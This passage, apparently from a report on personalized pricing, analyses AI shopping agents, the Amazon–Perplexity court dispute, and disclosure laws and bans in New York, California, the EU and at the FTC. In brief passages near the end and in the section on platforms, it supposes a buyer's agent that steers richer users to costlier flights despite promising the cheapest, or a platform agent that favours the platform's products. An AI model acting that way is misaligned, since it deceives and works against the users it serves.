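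Xie models a seller's agent that offers each buyer a personalized price and a buyer's agent that decides whether to accept it. Each agent's owner gives it instructions in advance and cannot easily override it during a deal.

Let v be what the product is worth to the buyer. Neither agent knows v exactly. From its data, the seller's agent estimates it as m^S, and the buyer's agent, which has different data, estimates it as m^B. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, so its agent charges (1 − η)m^S. The buyer tells her agent to keep at least a share σ of the value for her, so it pays no more than (1 − σ)m^B. They trade only if

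(1 − η)m^S ≤ (1 − σ)m^B.

Suppose both owners think the buyer should keep 20% of the value, so η and σ are both 0.2. If the seller's agent estimates the value at $100, it charges $80. If the buyer's agent estimates it at $90, it will pay at most $72, so it refuses. The sale fails even if the product costs only $30 to supply and both owners would have been happy with a price of $75.

When both sides use the same share, they can't trade if the seller's estimate is above the buyer's. The seller can allow for some disagreement by promising a larger share than the buyer requires. If it promises 30% and the buyer requires 20%, they can trade as long as the seller's estimate is no more than about 14% above the buyer's. The seller can also treat its promised price as a maximum, as it does later in Xie's paper, and let its agent charge less. But the agent then has to guess how much less to charge,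 which gives the seller another reason to learn the buyer's limit.

### What proof can settle

Two agents may fail to agree because the buyer's agent suspects that the seller broke its promise, because they disagree about the value, or because their owners want different shares. Proof can remove the suspicion and sometimes the disagreement about value, but it can't reconcile owners who want different shares.

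Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or $300 to a buyer. The seller's data suggest $300 and are right 78% of the time. The buyer's agent has data that suggest $100 and are right 72% of the time. Both accuracies come from one of Xie's numerical examples. Both sides still want the buyer to keep 20%.

| What the agents know | Seller's estimate | Price | Buyer's estimate | Buyer's limit | Trade? |
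|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own data | $256 | $205 | $156 | $125 | No |
| The buyer's agent also knows what the seller's data suggest | $256 | $205 | $216 | $173 | No |
| Both know what both sets of data suggest | $216 | $173 | $216 | $173 | Yes |

Evidence about the seller's data raises the buyer's estimate, but not enough for a trade, because the seller's agent hasn't yet taken the buyer's data into account. The buyer and seller trade once both agents use all the data.

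Proof that the seller followed its rule shows that $205 is 80% of the seller's estimate, rather than the most the seller thought it could get. A buyer's agent that trusts the rule can divide $205 by 0.8 to find the estimate of $256, which tells it what the seller's data suggest without seeing the data. But the proof can't show that $256 is the right estimate. And if the seller had promised only 10% off, it would charge $194 even after the agents had agreed on an estimate of $216, and the buyer's agent would still refuse.

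Proof can also change the instructions that buyers and sellers give their agents. In another of Xie's examples, a product has a 30% chance of being worth $300 and is otherwise worth $100. The buyer can tell her agent to keep either 5% or 25% of the value. The seller can let its agent choose any price or bind it to a price that even a doubtful buyer's agent will accept. Without proof, the seller leaves its agent free and the buyer insists on 25%. When the seller can prove that it has bound its agent, it does so, and the buyer asks for only 5%. The seller's average profit per offer rises from $85 to $104, before the cost of the proof. The buyer's average gain also rises, from $47 to $56, because every offer now leads to a sale.

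Xie chose these numbers to illustrate that such an outcome is possible, so they don't show how common it is. Buyers can also lose when sellers provide proof. If a buyer would have bought anyway, evidence that she values the product highly may only persuade her agent to accept a higher price. Sellers may therefore supply too much of this evidence and too little of the kind that mainly saves buyers the trouble of checking.

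### How past overcharging affects later prices

The buyer's agent can also remember how a seller behaved. Xie represents this with a number r, called relationship distance, which starts at 1. The seller's expected profit from any price is divided by r, because a buyer who has had bad offers searches elsewhere more often. After each offer, r becomes

1 + ρ(r − 1) + γ × (price − buyer's limit),

up to some maximum. The last term counts only if the price is above the limit and the buyer's side can link the offer to the seller's lasting identity. The number ρ measures how slowly a bad record fades, and γ measures how much each dollar of overcharging adds.

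Suppose ρ is 0.78 and each $100 above the limit adds 1.5 to r. An offer $40 above the limit raises r from 1 to 1.6, so the same price would earn the seller 37.5% less next time. After five more offers within the limit, r falls to 1.17 and the loss shrinks to about 15%. The penalty applies even if the buyer's agent refused the high price, because the offer still showed what the seller was willing to try.

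A seller that cares enough about future sales therefore keeps its price low enough for even the most skeptical buyer's agent to accept, while one that cares little about them charges a high price that only some agents accept. For sellers in between, the best price today depends on how much damage earlier offers have done. The restraint disappears if the seller can start again under a new name.

This resembles the lost orders that Anderson and Simester measured among catalog customers who had overpaid. Software agents don't resent prices, but their owners can tell them to avoid certain sellers. Xie has no data on whether owners would. Keeping the record could also reveal the buyer's limit. A seller that learned exactly how far its price exceeded that limit could subtract the excess from its price, so any shared record would have to be vague about the amount.

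### Sellers that block agents

An agent cannot compare prices or bargain if sellers keep it out. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked.

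A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court paused the order and then overturned it on August 4. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

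Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

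The ruling covers only the federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and it is not a final judgment. Amazon may still be able to rely on its terms of service. A court could also rule differently on an agent that acts more independently, or that contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers.

The kind of agent the court allowed may not help buyers avoid personalized prices, because it works through the customer's own computer and account, so the shop can still connect each visit to her purchase history. An agent that hid her identity by contacting the shop from the agent maker's servers would face more legal risk. If shops could also require agents to identify themselves, they would know which customers had one, and in the car-rental example, that knowledge was enough to eliminate the savings.

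Sellers can also obstruct agents without going to court. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, assistants with the power to cancel the add-on did so in time in 97% of rentals, but in only 13% when the firm accepted cancellations only by phone. Few firms in the main simulation obstructed cancellation. Most chose to earn a transparency badge, which required them to list both fees openly and not obstruct cancellation. The badge made renters more likely to choose them, but it would be worth less to firms whose customers never read the terms.

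Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may instead require customers to use the platform's own agent. That agent can use the platform's data and may work more smoothly, but it may favor the platform's preferred products or ignore offers elsewhere. Amazon already offers agents that work beyond its marketplace. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's Shop Direct program lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me feature can buy tens of millions of them for customers.

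Websites also have a practical reason to limit agents, because automated visits cost money to serve and may not lead to a sale. Adobe figures cited by Guo and colleagues show that traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was nearly eight times as high in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, though from a small base. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a system that lets sites charge automated visitors for access. If shops charged agents one cent a page, checking one page at each of 100 shops would cost a dollar, which would be worthwhile for a $400 flight but not for a jar of jam.

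## What do disclosure rules, data rights and bans change?

Laws on personalized pricing affect buyers partly by changing how they behave. A shopper who sees a notice that a price is personalized may go to another store or refuse a price she would otherwise have paid. A right to delete data lets her choose which records the seller keeps. If sellers obey a ban on personalized prices, buyers gain nothing by withholding or masking their data, but some may lose the discount that made a purchase affordable.

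### The law in December 2026

In 1996, a Manhattan shopper sued Victoria's Secret for sending catalogs that listed the same items at different prices. A New York court dismissed the claim because offering special savings to repeat or new customers was an accepted business practice (Li, Li and Wang, *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing*, 2020).

New York law requires a business that sets a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display a notice beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A Pricing*, 2025). The law took effect in November 2025, according to *Your Data, Your Price*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a federal court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law, calling the notice "plainly factual."

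The law exempts insurers, many financial institutions and offers that give subscribers a price below their contract price. Ride companies can also use location data without giving notice if they use it only to calculate a fare from distance and time. The attorney general must first send a seller a letter with a deadline for fixing the problem. A seller risks a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation only if it continues after the deadline.

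The federal government has also moved toward disclosure. In the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 19, 2026), the agency acknowledges that Congress has not authorized it to ban personalized pricing outright. But it argues that hiding the practice is probably unfair or deceptive under existing law when shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. It says sellers should therefore disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis, and which types of data they used.

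The FTC took comments on the proposal until September 25, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. The proposed statement would create no new legal duty, so the agency would still have to prove in each case that a seller broke an existing law. It leaves open whether a personalized price can be unfair even with full disclosure.

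Since 2022, European Union consumer law has required online sellers to tell shoppers when a price has been personalized through automated decision-making. The law does not require sellers to show what other shoppers pay.

Several US states and cities have chosen bans instead:

- **New Jersey:** The governor signed a ban on July 23, 2026, as ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reports. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) explains that it covers personal data collected online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores.
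- **New York State:** The legislature passed a ban in June and sent it to the governor, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*.
- **New York City:** The City Council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban Passes Council 44-5* (2026) reports that Seattle had enacted a similar one in October. The mayor supports the New York bill, and EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, from a privacy group, urged him to sign it.
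- **California:** A ban on personalized pricing by retailers, AB 2564, passed the Assembly 42–21 in May and the Senate 22–14 on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). It died because the Assembly never held the final vote needed to accept the Senate's changes.

### What a buyer can do with a notice

New York's notice is the same whether the shopper is getting a discount or paying a surcharge. A shopper who sees it learns that the seller used her data, but not whether she is paying more than other people. Without knowing that, she may turn down a bargain or overpay.

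Under the FTC's proposal, a buyer would learn more about how her price was set. The agency thinks that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people, but that a seller could satisfy the law by explaining that the price reflects an estimate of the buyer's willingness to pay, based on her past purchases from the same account. It expects informed buyers to protect themselves by using private browsing or a virtual private network, choosing another retailer or not buying.

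Choosing another retailer is the most reliable of these, because a shopper only needs to compare two prices. Private browsing brought small savings at best in the audits of travel sites, and it doesn't hide purchases tied to an account. Disclosing which data a seller uses helps only if people can tell whether the data raises or lowers their price. Most can guess that a history of expensive purchases raises it. But the lottery participants who rated film genres knew exactly which answers the model would use and still didn't know how to lower their price.

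A detailed notice may lose the seller more sales than a vague one. The FTC cites an experiment by Priester and colleagues (2020), in which people judged prices based on individual data less fair than prices set for broad groups. Some buyers will leave because the price seems unfair. Others may hold back from buying, as Porat's participants did after seeing a price change in response to their choices, though a one-sentence warning added little effect beyond what chance could explain.

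New York's law also makes it possible to compare customers who are shown the notice with customers who may not be. From November 2025, a delivery app that personalizes its prices had to show the notice in Manhattan, but the law did not require one in New Jersey. If orders from returning customers fell in Manhattan relative to New Jersey, the notice would be a likely cause. Comparing what the same customers paid later would help show whether they had left for good or waited for a discount.

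### How secrecy can lower prices

Disclosure can also hurt buyers when it solves a problem for the seller. Li and colleagues model a monopolist that decides whether to pay for a system that recognizes returning customers, then sells to the same people twice. In one version, buyers can see whether the seller has the system, while in the other they guess from its first price.

Suppose, as before, that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the good costs nothing to supply. If buyers can see whether the seller has a tracking system, the seller does without one and charges 5 on both visits, earning 5 per buyer. Tracking strategic buyers would earn it only 4.5 per buyer, even if the system were free.

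Buyers who can't see the tracking system have reason to doubt a seller who charges 5 and denies tracking them. If they believed the denial, half of them would buy at 5. The seller could then use tracking to keep charging those customers 5 and offer everyone else 2.50, which would earn it an extra 0.625 per buyer. The table applies the model's reasoning to this example for three tracking costs per buyer.

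| Can buyers see whether the seller tracks? | Cost of tracking | Does it track? | First price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | No | 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| No | 0.10 | Yes | 3 | 4.40 | 3.25 | 7.65 |
| No | 0.40 | No | 4 | 4.90 | 3.05 | 7.95 |
| No | 0.70 | No | 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 7.50 |

When a tracking system costs 0.10, the seller will use one. Buyers expect this and refuse high first prices, so the seller earns less than if it could prove that it had no system. When the system costs 0.40, the seller can prove that it has none by cutting its first-visit price to 4. Only people who value the good below 4 then refuse, and selling to them later at 2 would bring in 0.40, no more than the system costs. At 0.70, tracking would never be profitable, so buyers believe that the seller has no system even without a price cut.

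A law that makes tracking visible provides this proof, so the seller no longer needs to cut its first price. Li and colleagues conclude that transparency raises profit but lowers consumer surplus and total surplus. They also find that the main mechanism still holds when sellers compete or buyers can hide their identity.

This result assumes that buyers already suspect tracking. If the buyers in this example were naive, a seller that tracked them secretly would charge 5.71 on the first visit, and consumer surplus would be 2.24. A notice that made them strategic would lead the seller to give up tracking, and consumer surplus would rise to 2.50. So disclosure is most likely to help people who would otherwise not know that their purchases affect later prices.

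New York's notice also comes later than the disclosure in the model. A shop that charges all new customers the same introductory price has not yet used their data, so it doesn't have to warn them. A customer may first see the notice on her second visit, after her first purchase has shown that she will pay a high price. At that point, the notice can only make her more careful about later purchases.

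### Rights over data

European law lets people ask a company to erase their data or stop using it for direct marketing. California's privacy act lets people have businesses delete their data and opt out of its sale. It also generally bars businesses from charging people more for using those rights, unless the difference reflects the value of their data. The state's attorney general is examining how the act applies to personalized pricing, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

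The effect of a right to delete depends on which records people erase. Letting buyers erase their past purchases for free can hurt them as a group, whereas keeping browsing data from outside the shop private helps them in Rhodes and Zhou's model. A lawmaker who relied on these models would give people stronger rights over data that sellers buy from brokers than over a shop's own sales records.

Under the FTC's proposal, a seller that bases prices on personal data without checking that people agreed to have it collected for that purpose may break the law. A shop could ask its own customers for consent, but would find it much harder to verify consent for a profile that a broker assembled from dozens of apps.

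Buyers might also want to correct their data. Under US credit law, a company that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell her so, and she can get a free copy and dispute errors. The FTC cites this as a precedent for disclosing the basis of personalized prices.

Suppose 60 of 100 buyers value a good at 10 and the other 40 at 4, and the seller's model misclassifies a fifth of each group. The seller then offers 12 high-value buyers a price of 4 and 8 low-value buyers a price of 10. If buyers can correct errors with proof, the 8 low-value buyers do so and pay 4, but they gain nothing because the good is worth only 4 to them. The 12 high-value buyers keep quiet and continue to save 6 each. The seller earns 32 more from the 8 new sales, so it has a reason to offer corrections even without a law. Buyers would share the gain if the seller charged slightly less than its estimate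 of their value, as it might if it were unsure of that estimate. But a right to change data without proof would let buyers mask their data for free.

### What a ban removes

If a ban stops a seller from using purchase histories, buyers have no reason to refuse worthwhile offers, and the seller has no reason to reward them for buying early. In the two-visit market, strategic buyers would lose their low first price when 60% of them are high-value. A ban would help naive buyers when only 30% are high-value, because the seller would go back to charging everyone 4. When shops compete, as in the example of a street with a shop at each end, a ban can also raise the average price.

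A ban also has to be believable. If buyers think a seller is still secretly tracking them, they will keep holding back, as they do in Li and colleagues' model when they can't see the system. Like the volunteers who audited Uber and Instacart, inspectors wouldn't be able to tell from a price alone why it differed, so they would need the seller's records.

Most of the disagreement over bans is about discounts. California's bill would have allowed price differences based solely on the cost of serving different customers. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2564* (2026), it would also have allowed discounts with publicly disclosed criteria if the retailer offered them to everyone who qualified. New York City's bill exempts "legitimate and transparent" discounts and rewards, including those for students and veterans.

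The single-visit market with 60 high-value and 40 low-value buyers illustrates what such an exemption can preserve. Suppose 40 of the 100 buyers are students, 10 of them high-value and 30 low-value. The table gives averages per buyer under four rules.

| Rule | Prices | Who doesn't buy | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 or 4, by willingness to pay | Nobody | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
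| Ban without exemptions | 10 | All low-value buyers | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ban that allows public discounts | 10, or 4 for students | Low-value buyers who aren't students | 6.6 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Ban that allows all discounts | 10, or 4 with a personal coupon | Nobody | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

A public student discount saves three-quarters of the sales that a complete ban would lose. It also leaves some money with buyers, because the seller can't tell which students would pay more. Allowing every discount would defeat the ban, because a list price of 10 with personal coupons for 6 off is the same as personalized pricing. The FTC cites a 1965 opinion in which the Supreme Court said it is deceptive to claim falsely that a product ordinarily sells for an inflated price. That would rule out a list price that nobody pays, but not one that most customers pay.

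Public criteria for personalized prices only work if buyers can't easily fake them. The home decor retailer that chose a daily coupon for each customer gave larger ones to people who seemed to need persuading. If it had to publish that rule, customers would try to look reluctant to buy. A law requiring public criteria would therefore end such coupons in practice, even without banning them.

### The case for each side

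Consumer groups argue that shoppers can't protect themselves from a practice that Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies* calls "largely invisible." According to Bot Mutiny, Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said that New York City's ban would spare eight million people from guessing whether their searches or the items they hover over affect the price. The masking experiments support Gedye's point, because shoppers who read a notice still have to guess what the seller infers from their data. Gedye also expects the ban to lead some companies to change their pricing nationwide.

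Some prices may be objectionable even if they leave buyers no worse off on average. The FTC's examples include a hotel that charges more to someone traveling to a funeral, a ride company that charges more in a medical emergency, and a shop that raises the price of a security camera for a recent crime victim. These buyers are all willing to pay a lot, and measures of consumer surplus give their payments no special weight. The FTC's proposal would require sellers to disclose such prices, but a notice is little help to someone on the way to the hospital, so these cases are the strongest argument for a ban.

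Most employers in Dubé and Misra's estimates would have paid less under personalized pricing than under the most profitable uniform price. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's claim that "you only stand to lose" when companies use personal data to set prices is therefore not true of everyone.

Businesses argue that a ban would take away discounts people want. The California Retailers Association called AB 2564 "overly broad" and warned that it would endanger individualized discounts and rewards programs, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. But the association also said that consumers deserve protection from unfairly high prices based on their data, and that the legislature should address this. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce made the same argument about loyalty programs against an earlier bill by the same sponsor.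 The sponsor withdrew that bill after a committee narrowed it to groceries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sponsor Pulls California Data-Based Pricing Bill* (2025).

Uber Eats lets restaurants target discounts using people's searches and past orders. Discussing New York City's ban, Uber spokesperson Josh Gold said that without this targeting, small restaurants with limited marketing budgets would find it harder to reach customers and compete with national chains. Council speaker Julie Menin replied that the bill would not affect discounts, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*.

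Suppose a restaurant makes $10 on a meal and wants to offer $5 off to attract 20 newcomers. If it can limit the discount to them, it earns an extra $100. If it also has to give the discount to 100 regulars who would have paid full price, it loses $400 overall. That supports Gold's argument, but the restaurant could instead advertise $5 off everyone's first order. A public rule like that targets newcomers fairly well without estimating what each person would pay.

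The ban won't have much effect if Menin's reassurance covers every discount. If the city treats a coupon based on someone's search history as "legitimate and transparent," sellers can raise list prices and use coupons to personalize what people pay. If it doesn't, Gold is right that some existing discounts will end. There was similar confusion about the California bill. Crowell & Moring's *Surveillance Pricing Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stated that the bill did not preserve discounts, whereas the Assembly's analysis listed an exception for public ones.

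In the models with one seller and strategic buyers, a ban on using purchase histories often raises profit because it commits the seller not to use them. Companies that fight such bans may therefore believe that most of their customers are naive, though they may also worry about lawsuits, compliance costs and losing the discounts that win customers from rivals.

### When the buyer's own agent shapes the price

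New York's notice requirement applies to businesses that set prices. A shopping agent might recommend a $300 flight to a rich user and a $100 flight to a poor one, but it doesn't set either price, and each flight costs the same for everyone. The text of the law therefore doesn't require a notice on the recommendation, and a ban on charging people different prices for the same good wouldn't cover it either.

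The general law against deception might apply if the agent's operator promised to find the cheapest flight and the agent then steered richer users to more expensive ones. But the examples in the FTC's proposal all involve sellers, and the proposal doesn't address steering by a buyer's agent. A rule aimed at steering would have to cover recommendations, for example by requiring an agent to disclose when it used financial data to choose what to show.

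The law is more likely to apply when an agent leaks its user's budget and the seller uses it. New York defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, which seems broad enough to include a budget inferred from messages sent through the user's account. The seller would then have to display the notice, but the user may never see it if the agent completes the purchase alone. To be useful, the notice would have to be in a form that agents can recognize, so that they can pass it on or check another shop.

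Bans could also affect automated bargaining. One version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, defines surveillance pricing as the use of an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods. A seller's AI agent arguably does this if it accepts $70 from one buyer and holds out for $120 from another because of their counteroffers. A court might decide that a counteroffer is part of a negotiation rather than personal data. Otherwise, sellers might stop letting their agents bargain, and buyers would lose any advantage from having an agent that bargains well.
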